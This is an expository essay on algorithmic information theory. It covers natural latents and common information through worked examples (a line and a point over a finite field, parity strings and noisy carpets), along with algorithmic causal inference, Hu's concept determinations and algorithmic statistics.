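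Take a finite field with 2^1000 elements, a set in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division follow the usual rules. Each element takes 1,000 bits to write down. Choose a slope a, an intercept b and a coordinate c from the field at random, and let d = ac + b, so that the line with slope a and intercept b passes through the point (c, d). The line and the point each take 2,000 bits to describe. Together they take only 3,000, because someone who knows the line needs only c to locate the point. Their mutual information is therefore again 1,000 bits.

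For five possible latents, the table gives the length in bits of the best description that uses each one.

| Latent | Line and point together (minimum 3,000) | Worse of the two alone (minimum 2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| The slope | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| The line | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| The point | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| The line and the point | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Strings that satisfy mediation are easy to find. The line is one, since given the line, no more bits are needed to specify the line itself and 1,000 more specify the point. Razenshteyn (2011), in *Common information revisited*, states the general problem this way, as finding one message that helps to rebuild both strings and one further message for each string. But the line fails redundancy by 1,000 bits, because the point lies on about 2^1000 lines and does not determine which was chosen. The slope fails both conditions,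 because the point alone contains no information about it.

### Why no latent does better

The table leaves open whether a better-chosen string would work, but a counting argument in *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (Shen, 2011) rules this out. Any two points have at most one line in common, so if each of M lines passes through t of M points, the lines account for about M·t²/2 distinct pairs of points. There are only about M²/2 pairs in total, so t is at most about √M, and there are at most about M√M ways to choose one of the lines and one of the points on it.

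Now suppose that a latent takes k bits, and that the line and the point each take h more bits once the latent is given. A program that has the latent can list every line and every point that needs at most h more bits. There are about 2^h of each, so at most about 2^(1.5h) of the listed points and lines fit together, and 1.5h bits are enough to pick out the right pair. But the pair has a complexity of 3,000 bits, so

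k + 1.5h ≥ 3,000.

The latent's mediation error is at least k + 2h − 3,000 bits, and its redundancy error is at least k + h − 2,000 bits. These bounds sum to 2(k + 1.5h) − 5,000, which is at least 1,000 because k + 1.5h is at least 3,000. The sum has the same lower bound, up to logarithmic slack, if the line and the point need different numbers of extra bits. So any latent's two errors add up to at least the shared information. If a latent has no redundancy error, then k + h = 2,000, so k must be zero to satisfy k + 1.5h ≥ 3,000.

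Chernov, Muchnik and colleagues (2002), in *Upper semi-lattice of binary strings*, prove a bound for a similar example, a random pair of perpendicular lines in three dimensions, and Shen states it for a point and a line. For any string z,

K(z) ≤ 2K(z|x) + 2K(z|y), up to logarithmic slack.

To compute the same 1,000-bit summary from the line and from the point, one would need at least 500 bits of help in total.

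The overlapping strings at the start have the same complexities as the line and the point (2,000, 2,000 and 3,000 bits). So no formula that uses only these three numbers can determine whether two strings have a natural latent.

Muchnik proved that every sufficiently complex string, not just one that encodes a point or line over a finite field, has a partner of about the same complexity that shares about half its information, and that this half can't be extracted as a string. The theorem doesn't show that such partners are common in the world.

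### Pairs that almost have a latent

Noisy measurements are a more familiar case. Suppose that two people copy down a million tosses of a fair coin, and each gets 1% of the tosses wrong, at random and independently. The copies share about 860,000 bits. In Shannon's setting, Gács and Körner asked at what rate two people could extract identical random bits from their sources without communicating. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) restates their answer, which is that the rate is zero unless each source contains an identical component. The copies have no such component, because heads in one copy could be matched with either heads or tails in the other, and so could tails. The rate is therefore zero, even though the copies agree on 98% of the tosses.

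The definition of a natural latent is less strict here because it allows for errors. With the true record of the tosses as the latent, the two copies together take about 21,000 bits more than the minimum, and a single copy takes about 81,000 bits more. Those errors are about 12% of the shared information, compared with at least 100% for the line and the point.

An example from Chernov and colleagues comes closer still. Let x consist of 1,000 pairs of random blocks, each block 1,000 bits long. A coin toss selects one block from each pair, and y consists of the selected blocks. A few bits are enough to locate any one selected block in x or y, but identifying all the blocks of x that are in y takes all 1,000 coin tosses. Chernov and colleagues prove that there is no largest string that is easy to compute from both x and y. Still, y is a very good approximate latent, because it satisfies mediation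 and misses redundancy by only 1,000 bits, compared with the roughly 999,000 bits that x and y share.

Exact common information is therefore too strict a test. The line and the point, unlike pairs that narrowly fail it, would still fail if the test allowed a reasonable tolerance.

### Agreeing on a secret

Romashchenko and Zimand (2017), in *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic information theory*, interpret the shared 1,000 bits as the length of a secret key that two people can agree on in public, even if nobody can extract those bits from each string separately. Suppose Alice has the line, Bob has the point, and an eavesdropper hears everything they say. Alice announces the slope a, and Bob calculates the intercept b = d − ac. Alice and Bob can now use b as a 1,000-bit secret key, because the eavesdropper has heard only a, which contains no information about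 b.

Romashchenko and Zimand prove that this works for any two strings. If Alice holds x and Bob holds y, the longest secret key they can agree on by talking in public is as long as the mutual information of x and y, up to logarithmic slack. The method uses randomness and has a small chance of failure. Alice and Bob must also know K(x), K(y) and K(x,y) in advance, which no program can compute in general.

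Romashchenko and Zimand's protocol exchanges about as many bits as the smaller of K(x|y) and K(y|x). For the line and the point, that is 1,000 bits, the length of the slope. They also show that any protocol that always exchanges fewer bits than this, by a fixed fraction, produces almost no key for some strings.

This gives mutual information a clear meaning without probabilities, but it doesn't give Alice and Bob a natural latent. The 1,000 bits of mutual information determine how long a key they can agree on, but which key they get depends on what Alice announces. If she announces the intercept instead, Bob can calculate the slope (as long as c is not zero), and the slope becomes the key. The slope and the intercept are independent random strings.

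In the bar, background knowledge removed a distraction, the shared glass, but it can also create a natural latent. If every observer already knows the slope, describing the line takes 1,000 more bits, describing the point takes 2,000, and describing both takes 2,000. The intercept is then a perfect natural latent, because it can be computed from either the line or the point, and they share no other information. If every observer knows the intercept instead, the slope is the natural latent. So two communities that start from different facts could each find a natural latent in the same pair of strings, and the two latents would share no information.

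### A parity check

Let p and q be independent random strings of 1,000 bits. Let r be their bitwise exclusive-or, so each bit of r is 0 if the corresponding bits of p and q agree and 1 if they differ. Disk arrays use this rule to protect data. If p, q and r are stored on three separate disks and one disk fails, the other two are enough to restore its contents.

Each of the strings p, q and r has a complexity of 1,000 bits. Any two together have 2,000, so no pair shares information. All three together also have 2,000, since any two determine the third. An observer who looked for categories by connecting pairs of strings that share information would leave p, q and r unconnected, even though they are not independent: describing them separately takes 1,000 bits more than describing them together.

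With an empty latent, each string gets its shortest description, but describing all three together takes 1,000 bits more than necessary. A full latent, consisting of p and q, gives the shortest description of all three together, but describing any single string then takes 2,000 bits instead of 1,000. Using only p as the latent fails both conditions by 1,000 bits, because q and r still need 1,000 bits each and p doesn't help describe q alone.

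No other latent has a smaller total error. Suppose a latent takes k bits to describe and each string takes h more bits given the latent. Because two strings determine the third, the latent and 2h more bits are enough to describe all three, so k + 2h ≥ 2,000. The mediation error is at least k + 3h − 2,000 and the redundancy error is at least k + h − 1,000. Their sum is therefore at least 2(k + 2h) − 3,000, which is at least 1,000 bits.

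The line and the point share information, but it cannot be found in either one alone. In the parity check, no single string contains the shared information. Many ordinary concepts may be partly like this. For example, whether a key fits a lock depends on both, so someone who examined only one of them could not tell.

Three people who each hold one of the strings can still agree on a secret by talking. Each person cuts their string in half. The holder of p announces its first half, the holder of q announces its second half, and the holder of r announces the exclusive-or of its two halves. Everyone can then work out all three strings. An eavesdropper cannot work out the second half of p, so that half can serve as a 500-bit key. Romashchenko and Zimand's formula for three people gives the same length. It takes the complexity of all the strings together and subtracts the number of bits the three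 must announce before everyone knows every string, which here is 2,000 − 1,500. They work through the case of three people who each hold one of three points on a line. In our field that key is also 500 bits long, although no two of the points share any information.

Muchnik (2002) uses exclusive-or to make a related point about learning. Suppose two observers know q and want to remember how to get p from it. One could store p itself. The other could store r and recover p as the exclusive-or of r and q. Each has stored 1,000 bits, the fewest possible. The observers have the same data and equally short descriptions of it, but the strings they stored, p and r, have nothing in common.

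### Concepts built from parity

In *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, Zhengmian Hu uses parity to model how concepts fit together. Hu calls a collection of strings a determination if a short program can compute each string from all the others. The strings p, q and r form a determination. Two strings form a determination only if they carry the same information. An agent can divide the record of its experience, A, into concepts B and C when A, B and C form a determination.

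Hu proves that adding one string can turn any collection into a determination. The added string need be no longer than the most bits that any one of the originals requires given the rest. For the line and the point this is 1,000 bits, and a + c can serve as the added string. Someone with the line can subtract a from it to find c, and so the point, while someone with the point can subtract c to find a, and then calculate b. Unlike a natural latent, a completing string exists for any collection, but it is closer to a record of differences than to a summary of what is shared. Computing a + c requires both the line and the point, and if the two original strings were identical, the completing string would be empty.

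Many divisions of the same experience satisfy the definition, so Hu measures how natural each one is by its excess information,

K(B) + K(C) − K(A),

the number of bits wasted by describing the concepts separately. It is the sum of the mutual information of B and C and any information in them that is not in A. In the bar with three kinds of drink, the division into three independent groups has none. Dividing the eight shots of vodka into single shots has an excess of 120,000 − 50,000 = 70,000 bits, because it repeats the recipe seven times.

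So a natural latent describes what several parts have in common, whereas minimising Hu's measure, excess information, favours a division whose parts have little in common. The two are related in one case that Hu analyses, where a boundary separates two parts and can be recovered from either. For example, if each part of a divided photograph records the coordinates of its pixels, either part is enough to recover the outline of the cut. If the whole photograph also determines the boundary, and the parts share nothing else, then the excess information is exactly the complexity of the boundary, and the boundary satisfies both conditions for a natural latent.

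The approaches fail in opposite ways on the two examples. In the line example, the agent's whole experience is the line and the point, which together take 3,000 bits. Dividing this experience into the line and the point gives an excess of 1,000 bits. Dividing it into the line and the coordinate c gives none, so an agent could think of a line and a position along it. But an agent could equally well think of a point and the slope of a line through it, which also gives no excess. In the parity example, dividing the record into any two of p, q and r gives no excess.

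Unlike a natural latent, a division with no excess always exists. But there may be several such divisions that have little to do with each other, whereas any two natural latents can be computed from each other. For example, one observer may end up with p and q as concepts and another with q and r. Each can translate the other's whole system, but the second observer can learn nothing about r from p alone.

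Hu proves that the number of divisions with an excess of at most L bits is no more than about 2^L times a power of the complexity of A. But one division always qualifies, in which one concept is the whole experience and the other is empty. Hu replies that concepts must come with actual compression methods that run on limited computing power. A concept that covers everything will then lose parts of the data to concepts that compress them better. That may well work for pictures and text, but it gives no reason to choose between p and r, which are both random and can't be compressed by any method.

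### Competing for new data

Hu's concepts change by competing for data. When a new piece of data X arrives, the agent compares the division in which B absorbs X with the one in which C does. If the enlarged concepts contain X, this reduces to comparing K(X|B) with K(X|C), and X goes to the concept that describes it in fewer bits. With very simple compression methods, this becomes k-means clustering, which assigns each data point to the nearest cluster centre.

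The simplified rule fails on the parity example because it scores each concept separately, so it cannot detect that two concepts together explain the data perfectly. Suppose the agent has concepts p and q and then receives r. Describing r takes 1,000 bits given either concept alone, so the two tie. If the agent breaks the tie in favor of p and adds all of r to it, p becomes 1,000 bits longer, although p and q together already determined r. The agent could also test combinations of concepts, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

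The example of a point on a line raises a different difficulty. For a concept to take over data, the agent must be able to rearrange two linked determinations around a new connecting string, which Hu calls a pivot. Hu proves that this is sometimes impossible. Let A, C and Z be random field elements, and let B = ZA and D = Z + C. Then A, B and Z form a determination, as do Z, C and D, and Z links the two. A pivot would need a string X that forms one determination with A and C and another with B and D. But A and C in effect specify a line, and (B, D) is a random point on it. X would have to be easy to compute from the line and also from the point, so it could contain almost no information, yet it would need about 1,000 bits to form both determinations.

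Hu regards a pivot as an opportunity that may not arise. That seems right, but it means that the failure of common information also limits how an agent can revise its concepts, even in a theory that does not require concepts to be shared summaries.

### Seeds and the shared protocol

When several divisions are equally good, Hu lets one agent tell another which one it means. Suppose two agents watch the same video of a cat. One marks the cat in the first frame. The other starts from this mark, called a seed, and runs the same competition between concepts to follow the cat through the rest of the video. Formally, each of the two concepts gets a seed, and the agent chooses the division that minimises the bits needed to describe each concept given its seed.

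A seed of a few bits is enough for the parity example, because the first agent only has to specify which two of the three strings it uses. Hu also proves that the total length of the seeds is at least the excess information of the division they pick out, so short seeds can pick out only divisions with little excess. The theorem does not show that every division with little excess has short seeds. Hu notes that suitable seeds always exist, but the proof uses the complete concepts as their own seeds, so these seeds are no shorter than the concepts.

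Pointing at a drink in the bar works in much the same way, but Wentworth and Lorell wanted the strings themselves to fix the categories. Hu's agents have to share the procedure that expands a seed into a concept, including the reference machine, compression methods, computing budget and tie-breaking rule. They also need similar experience to apply it to. Hu proposes a public server that would fix the machine and a standard library, count every model or database a participant uses, and let anyone rerun the reconstruction of a concept or challenge it with a better one. Participants could check whether a claimed description works and how long it is, but not whether it is the shortest. Hu accepts that communities might adopt different machines, so agreement on concepts would depend partly on agreement about the protocol. Hu wants the server to make such choices explicit.

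The theorems about determinations do not depend on experiments, but the claim that competition finds concepts people would recognise does. The paper describes several procedures for text but reports no experiments with them. In one, groups of texts compete for each new text based on how well a language model predicts it from each group's examples. For future work, Hu proposes a test that would start with a deliberately weak compression program, let the competition build features over several rounds, and check whether those features do about as well on other tasks as the ones current training methods produce.

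## Matching designs on two objects: inferring a common cause without statistics

Wentworth expects good summaries to exist because physical influence is local. The particles in a water bottle can affect the far side of the room only through what lies in between, so a description of what lies in between screens off the rest. For random variables, this step is the causal Markov condition, which says that a variable is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008) states the same condition for objects that exist only once, using program lengths instead of probabilities.

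### Patterns that need explaining

If two companies sell T-shirts with the same sophisticated pattern, nobody believes their designers came up with it independently. Janzing and Steudel (2009) use this example in *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory*. Similarly, readers who find long matching passages in two texts conclude that one author copied the other or that both copied a third, and biologists attribute long stretches of DNA shared by two species to common descent.

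Janzing and Schölkopf turn this into a rule. If the algorithmic mutual information I(x:y) of two objects is significantly greater than zero, then either one object influenced the other or something else influenced both. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had proposed the same principle for statistical dependence.

Statistics cannot supply the rule for a single pair of objects. When two long strings are identical, a statistician can confidently reject independence if each pair of matching digits is a separate draw from one distribution. But if each whole string is a single draw, the strings may share no Shannon information, like the novel and its translation. Their algorithmic mutual information is large in both cases, as long as the strings are complex.

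Complexity matters because simple patterns can match without any link. Two photographs of plain white T-shirts, each a million pixels, agree at every pixel. A program can print such a photograph from its dimensions and the word "white", which takes perhaps 30 bits. Two strings cannot share more information than either contains, so the million matching pixels are at most about 30 bits of evidence. In Janzing and Schölkopf's example, two people are each asked to write down 1,000 binary digits, and both write 11001001000011111…. These are the digits of π, so both people could have chosen them independently, though the match looks like collusion to anyone who doesn't recognize them.

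Someone who had never heard of π would have kept suspecting collusion. A short program that turns x into y does not prove that x and y share much information, because x may itself have a short program that nobody has found. Independence is just as hard to establish. An encrypted letter and its original may pass every efficient test for being unrelated, although a short key turns one into the other. No general procedure can decide whether two strings are independent, whereas a statistical test can at least reject independence at a chosen significance level. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore treat the theory as an idealisation that can guide the design of practical methods.

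### The algorithmic Markov condition

Let x₁, …, xₙ be strings that describe n objects, and draw an arrow from each object to those it directly influences. The arrows must not form a loop. The parents of xⱼ, written paⱼ, are its direct causes, and ndⱼ stands for all the other strings that xⱼ does not influence, directly or indirectly. The local form of the algorithmic Markov condition is

I(xⱼ : ndⱼ | paⱼ*) = 0, up to a constant,

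for every j. Once we have the direct causes of an object, nothing else that lies outside its influence makes it easier to describe.

The factorized form is

K(x₁, …, xₙ) = K(x₁ | pa₁*) + … + K(xₙ | paₙ*), up to a constant.

According to this equation, one of the shortest ways to describe all the objects is to describe how each arises from its direct causes. Janzing and Schölkopf prove that the two forms are equivalent to each other and to a global form: if a set of strings blocks every path between two groups of strings, the groups share no information once that set is given. They prove this by turning program lengths into an artificial probability distribution, applying the known theorem for random variables, and translating the result back. The distribution is only a tool for the proof and is not meant to describe how the objects arose.

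The star in paⱼ* denotes the shortest program that outputs all the parents together. As in the chain rule, using this program instead of the parents reduces the error from logarithmic to constant, because the program's length also gives the parents' joint complexity. Janzing and Schölkopf chose the shortest program mainly because it makes the three forms exactly equivalent.

### Three carpets

Suppose a studio draws a carpet design whose shortest description is 20,000 bits long, and two factories each weave a carpet from it. Carpet A has 3,000 bits of flaws and carpet B has 4,000, and knowing the design and one set of flaws doesn't shorten the description of the other set. The carpets have complexities of 23,000 and 24,000 bits, and their joint complexity is 27,000 bits. They therefore share 23,000 + 24,000 − 27,000 = 20,000 bits.

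Given the design, describing A takes 3,000 bits, describing B takes 4,000, and describing both takes 7,000. The shared information is now 3,000 + 4,000 − 7,000 = 0 bits, so the design accounts for the whole match.

The factorized form lets us test causal hypotheses. The three objects together have a complexity of 27,000 bits, so a hypothesis is acceptable only if its terms add up to that.

| Hypothesis | Terms | Total in bits |
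|---|---|---|
| The design led to both carpets | K(C) + K(A\|C*) + K(B\|C*) | 27,000 |
| Someone drew the design from A, then wove B from it | K(A) + K(C\|A*) + K(B\|C*) | 27,000 |
| Someone drew the design from both carpets, which were unrelated | K(A) + K(B) + K(C\|(A,B)*) | 47,000 |
| The three objects are unrelated | K(A) + K(B) + K(C) | 67,000 |

The test rules out the last two hypotheses but cannot distinguish between the others. As Marx and Vreeken (2021) explain in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, the information x gives about y equals the information y gives about x, so the condition alone often does not determine the direction of an arrow.

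More objects can sometimes settle the direction of causation, as in an example from Janzing and Schölkopf with two pairs of strings. Suppose a printer makes two identical posters, x₁ and x₂, from a random design. A machine then trims 500 bits from one end of each, leaving y₁ without its left end and y₂ without its right end. If the full posters came first, x₁ should account for everything that y₁ and x₂ share, and it does, because x₁ and x₂ are identical. If the trimmed posters had come first, y₂ should account for everything that x₂ and y₁ share. But x₂ and y₁ both have the right end, which y₂ lacks, so they still share 500 bits given y₂, and the trimmed posters therefore did not come first.

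### Common causes and natural latents

The carpet design is also a natural latent for the two carpets, since either carpet determines it and it accounts for everything they share. But a common cause need not be a natural latent. Suppose the studio's drawing has a border of another 5,000 random bits, which both factories leave out. The drawing still screens off one carpet from the other, as the Markov condition requires. However, like the unrelated bits added to the vodka recipe, the border makes the drawing fail both conditions, here by 5,000 bits. The drawing without its border satisfies both.

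Sometimes no part of the cause can serve as a natural latent. The random line and the point on it fit a simple causal story in which the line comes first and an independent coordinate picks out the point. This satisfies the algorithmic Markov condition exactly, but the line and the point have no natural latent. So the argument from local influence shows that something screens off distant objects from each other, but not that anyone could recover a summary from each object separately. Natural abstraction also needs such a summary to be recoverable if observers who see different parts of the world are to converge. Wentworth and Lorell's diagrams over strings use the same factorization but add redundancy as a separate condition.

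Objects can also be causally linked when no two of them share information. In the parity check, r is the exclusive-or of two random strings p and q, and every pair looks unrelated. *Information-theoretic inference of common ancestors* (2010) shows how to detect links among larger groups. If the separate complexities of several strings add up to more than c times their joint complexity, at least c + 1 of the strings must have a common ancestor, where a string counts as its own ancestor. Otherwise, each independent source of information would reach at most c strings, so the separate descriptions could repeat it at most c times.

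For the parity check, the separate complexities add up to 3,000 bits and the joint complexity is 2,000, so at least two of the strings are causally linked. Adding a third carpet with 5,000 bits of flaws gives a stronger result. The three carpets have separate complexities that add up to 72,000 bits and a joint complexity of 32,000. Since 72,000 is more than twice 32,000, all three must have a common ancestor.

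### Where the condition comes from

Janzing and Schölkopf derive the condition from a model in which nature computes each object. A short program qⱼ produces xⱼ from its direct causes and an input string nⱼ of its own:

xⱼ = qⱼ(paⱼ, nⱼ).

The input holds whatever is specific to the object, such as the flaws in a carpet. The inputs must be algorithmically independent, which means none of them makes the others easier to describe.

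The proof adds the inputs to the diagram as extra objects, with an arrow from each nⱼ to xⱼ. This larger diagram satisfies the local condition. A short program computes each xⱼ from its parents, which now include nⱼ, so nothing else can shorten its description by more than a constant. Each nⱼ has no parents, and a short program can compute everything that nⱼ does not influence from the other inputs. Those inputs share no information with nⱼ, so nothing computed from them does either. Because the local condition implies the global one, the larger diagram satisfies both. In that diagram, paⱼ blocks every path between xⱼ and the original strings that xⱼ does not influence, so the global condition gives the local condition for the original diagram.

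The argument depends mostly on the independence of the inputs. If both factories had the same 2,000 bits of flaws for no reason, the carpets would still share 2,000 bits given the design, and the condition would fail. Janzing and Schölkopf would look for another cause, perhaps two looms from the same maker. That is sensible, but it means they would always treat a failure of independence as evidence against the diagram, never against the premise that the inputs are independent.

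They considered justifying the premise by the rule that similarities need a common past, but they derive that rule from the Markov condition, and the Markov condition from the premise. Because they saw that this argument would be circular, they adopt the premise as a first principle.

A counting argument gives some support for assuming that the inputs are independent. Among all pairs of n-bit strings, only about one in 2ᵏ shares k or more bits of algorithmic information, up to logarithmic slack, so we should expect two strings picked uniformly at random to be independent. But in a world with one history, the strings were not drawn from a distribution. The count therefore shows how unusual dependent inputs would be, but not that the actual inputs are independent.

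*Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics and causal inference* (Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf, 2015) applies the premise to deterministic physics. It postulates that a system's initial state shares no information with the law that governs the system, provided that the state was prepared without knowledge of the law. In one example, a stream of particles hits an uneven wall and bounces back. Only the positions of the outgoing particles contain information about the wall. If the process ran backwards, the particles would arrive in exactly the arrangement needed to cancel the wall's unevenness. The premise thus fits the familiar difference between past and future, which gives it some physical support.

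The claim that the two sets of flaws are independent is also a claim about how the world began. In a deterministic world, the flaws in a carpet have causes, such as a worn gear or a draught in the factory, and those causes have earlier ones. If we trace both sets of flaws back far enough, their independence has to come from different parts of the initial state sharing little information. (A world that one short program generates in full is a separate problem.) This claim doesn't need a probability distribution, but it serves much of the same purpose as independent noise in the statistical theory.

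### Background knowledge and the machine

The genomes of two unrelated people share a great deal of information because both people are human. To test whether two people are more closely related, Janzing and Schölkopf condition on a code h adapted to the human genome and ask whether the mutual information between the two genomes, I(s₁:s₂|h), is still above zero. They conclude that we must state the background information whenever we ask about a causal link, and in this sense they call causality a relative concept. Similarly, in statistics, the association between height and income depends on whether the sample includes children.

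The choice of background can also create a match. In the parity check, p and q share 1,000 bits if the background includes r, even though neither influenced the other. This is because r is a common effect of p and q, and knowing an effect can make its independent causes informative about each other. The background should therefore exclude anything the objects jointly produced.

Laws of nature are a harder case. Two laboratories in different galaxies that each measured the fine-structure constant to 30 digits would write down the same 100 bits or so. If no short formula gives the constant, those bits count as shared information, even though the laboratories had no contact. We could call the law a common cause or make it part of the background, but the strings alone give no basis for choosing.

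The equations hold up to constants that may depend on the reference machine. Janzing and Schölkopf point out that "up to a constant" has a clear meaning only for sequences of ever more complex strings. For three particular objects, someone has to decide how many shared bits are enough to indicate a link. Janzing and Schölkopf leave this threshold open and compare it to the cutoff in a statistical test. The choice of threshold hardly matters for carpets that share 20,000 bits, but it could determine whether the 100-bit constant counts as evidence of a link. Janzing and colleagues concede that the dependence on a machine could spoil the use of K in physics, and suggest that a future version might build its computing steps from realistic particle interactions.

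### Causal structure from compression

*Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (Liang, Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2025), a later paper from Schölkopf's group, drops the assumption that there is always a true causal diagram to recover. It starts from data collected in several environments, such as health and sleep records from several countries. The records have finite precision, the distributions can take any form, and nobody knows which mechanisms differ between countries or whether anyone intervened. Under these assumptions, the data cannot in general determine whether health affects sleep or sleep affects health.

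Liang and colleagues instead look for the program that compresses the data best. By their definition, X algorithmically causes Y if that program contains a step of the form "if X = …, then Y = …" and no step in the opposite direction. Causation is then a property of the chosen program, not of the distribution it computes. In their example, a program that describes an apple falling in Europe and an iron ball falling in Asia can store the acceleration due to gravity once and reuse it.

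No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so an upper bound called finite codebook complexity replaces it. The sender of a message first describes a codebook, which assigns a code to each possible record, and then sends the records in that code. The bound is the smallest total length of the two parts. To avoid programs that never halt, a restricted machine accepts only codebook programs from a list whose membership a computer can check. The list still includes a program for every possible codebook at the given precision, so the restriction does not rule out any distribution. The method does still use probabilities to choose code lengths.

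Liang and colleagues prove that causal structure saves space on some machines of this kind. If a machine stores mechanisms as tables, and one variable depends on only some of the others, separate tables for the mechanisms take up a vanishing fraction of the space of one joint table as the number of variables or their precision grows. A further result concerns reusing mechanisms across environments. With ten environments and 18 available mechanisms, choosing a mechanism separately for each environment takes about 42 bits. By their formula, first listing the mechanisms in use and then assigning them takes about 18 bits if the environments share two mechanisms and 33 if they share four. If they share seven, it takes 43 bits, slightly more than choosing separately.

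They tested the method on small artificial datasets. In one experiment, ten environments with ten samples each used two, four or seven mechanisms. Choosing the model that fitted best tended to recover the true number or overshoot it, while minimising the total length favoured fewer mechanisms when they described the data well enough. With more samples per environment, the method selected more mechanisms.

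Another experiment shows how compression can favour one direction when both fit every environment equally well. In five environments, X is random and Y is a multiple of X plus noise. These mechanisms need eight different numbers, because some environments share a variance or a slope. The exact values for the reverse description, with X as a multiple of Y plus noise, include 11 different numbers, because changing one original mechanism usually changes several of the reversed ones. With only ten samples per environment, the method chose fewer than the eight numbers that generated the data.

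Liang and colleagues also drop the requirement that mechanisms be independent. Suppose X and the noise in Y have the same variance, a number with many digits. Under Janzing and Schölkopf's rule for distributions, this coincidence is a reason to reject the hypothesis that X causes Y. Liang and colleagues can accept the hypothesis and store the number once. They therefore don't need an assumption about how the world began, but they also can't treat an unexplained match as a sign of a hidden cause.

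A computable measure depends more on the choice of machine. Complexity is the same on all universal machines up to a constant, but this is not true of the restricted ones. Liang and colleagues describe a restricted machine that stores every distribution as a complete table of the same size. Every codebook program then has the same length, so minimising the total length only selects the best fit and gives no reason to prefer any causal direction. They conjecture that a good restricted machine would rank codebooks in the same order as some universal machine, but nobody can compute the universal ranking to check. In their view, preferences between theories of causality are "fundamentally subjective".

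## One noisy image: separating structure from noise in a single string

A natural latent summarises what several strings have in common. With a single string there is nothing to compare, and any piece of its shortest program can serve as the latent. Yet someone looking at an old scan covered in specks can usually tell the drawing from the specks without seeing a second scan. Kolmogorov complexity alone doesn't make this distinction because, as *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) points out, it counts the bits that describe structure together with the bits that describe randomness. In the 1970s Kolmogorov proposed a way to separate them, which became the basis of algorithmic statistics.

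### Sets as models

In this theory, a model of a string x is a finite set S of strings that includes x. The complexity of the model, K(S), is the length of the shortest program that prints a complete list of S and halts. Given the list, log |S| bits are enough to give the position of x in it. The set and the position together make a two-part description of x, with length

K(S) + log |S|.

This can't be much less than K(x), since the two parts together produce x.

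A string x is typical of a set S if no description of x given S is much shorter than its position in S, so that K(x|S) is about log |S|. The randomness deficiency, log |S| − K(x|S), measures how much regularity in x the model S does not capture.

A model is sufficient if the two-part description of x that uses it is as short as K(x), up to a logarithmic term. The simplest sufficient model is the minimal sufficient statistic, and its complexity is the sophistication of x. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has sophistication near zero, because the set of all million-bit strings is simple and sufficient. A string of a million zeros also has sophistication near zero, because the set containing only that string is sufficient and very simple.

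### A drawing with a million pixels

Suppose a black-and-white drawing has a million pixels and a shortest description of 2,000 bits. A faulty scanner then flips 10,000 of the pixels, or 1%, at random. There are about 2^80,800 ways to choose 10,000 pixels from a million, so it takes about 80,800 bits to say which ones flipped. The flips have nothing to do with the drawing, so the noisy image has a complexity of about 82,800 bits.

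Suppose also that a rough outline of the drawing takes only 300 bits and gets 2% of the clean pixels wrong. The noisy image differs from this outline at about 29,600 pixels. The comparison of four possible models below leaves out the few dozen bits needed to state sizes and counts.

| Model | Bits for the set | Bits for the position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images with a million pixels | almost 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
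| Images that differ from the rough outline at 29,600 pixels | 300 | 192,400 | 192,700 |
| Images that differ from the clean drawing at 10,000 pixels | 2,000 | 80,800 | 82,800 |
| The noisy image alone | 82,800 | 0 | 82,800 |

The last two models are both sufficient. The single image is a poor summary because it includes every speck, whereas the set of images near the clean drawing takes only 2,000 bits to describe. If no simpler set is also sufficient, this set is the minimal sufficient statistic, and finding it amounts to removing the noise.

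A model can be needlessly complex even when the image is typical of it, as an example in Vereshchagin and Shen's survey *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) shows. If we remove one other noisy image from the set of images near the clean drawing, our image is still typical of what remains, but describing the set takes another 80,800 bits to say which image is missing. The two-part length includes these wasted bits. It is also easier to use in an argument between scientists, because anyone can compare the total lengths of two proposed descriptions, but nobody can compute the randomness deficiency.

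Kolmogorov's structure function shows the best model at each level of complexity. For a limit of α bits, it is

h(α) = the smallest log |S| among models S of x with K(S) ≤ α.

If the models in the table are the best available, the function starts near 1,000,000 and falls by about one bit for each extra bit of α, because specifying one more bit of x's position in a set halves the set. When α reaches 300 bits, the function drops to 192,400. It then falls at the earlier rate to about 190,700, drops to 80,800 when α reaches 2,000, and declines steadily to zero at 82,800. The function can never go below the line K(x) − α. It meets this line at the minimal sufficient statistic and follows it from there.

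### Emergence as several drops

People usually call a property emergent when a large system has it and the system's parts do not, but what counts as a new property tends to depend on the observer. In *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, Bédard and Bergeron (2022) propose a definition meant to be objective: a string displays emergence if its structure function has several drops. Between drops, a more complex model only gives more of the position of x. At a drop, the limit on model complexity becomes high enough to allow a new kind of model. A fall counts as a drop only if it exceeds the usual one bit per bit of model complexity by more than a small logarithmic threshold. Bédard and Bergeron call the models at the drops minimal partial models. Under the assumptions above, the image has two, one based on the outline and one based on the drawing.

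They prove that K(S|x) is at most logarithmic, so each of these models contains almost no information that isn't in the data. Given x and a model's complexity and size, one can find such a model by running all programs of the right length in parallel until one prints a small enough set that includes x. But this result applies to the first suitable set found, which a person might not recognise as a description of the drawing.

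They also prove that the height of a drop equals the reduction in randomness deficiency, up to logarithmic slack. The set of all images misses 1,000,000 − 82,800 = 917,200 bits of regularity. The outline model misses 192,700 − 82,800 = 109,900 bits, so the first drop accounts for 807,300 bits and the drawing accounts for the remaining 109,900. A third theorem shows that the more complex models nearly determine the simpler ones, at least when the drops are close together.

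Bédard and Bergeron illustrate the definition with a simulated gas. Particles move on a square grid, one step at a time, bouncing off the walls and passing through each other. The record x gives the number of particles at each site at every step but not their directions. Their encoding takes 11 million bits for 1,000 particles on a 100-by-100 grid over 1,000 steps. One model is the set of all histories that the rules allow for that grid, number of particles and number of steps. The starting positions and directions, which take about 6,800 bits, are enough to pick out one history. A slightly simpler model specifies only how many binary digits the number of steps has, and the history's position in the set then supplies the digits themselves.

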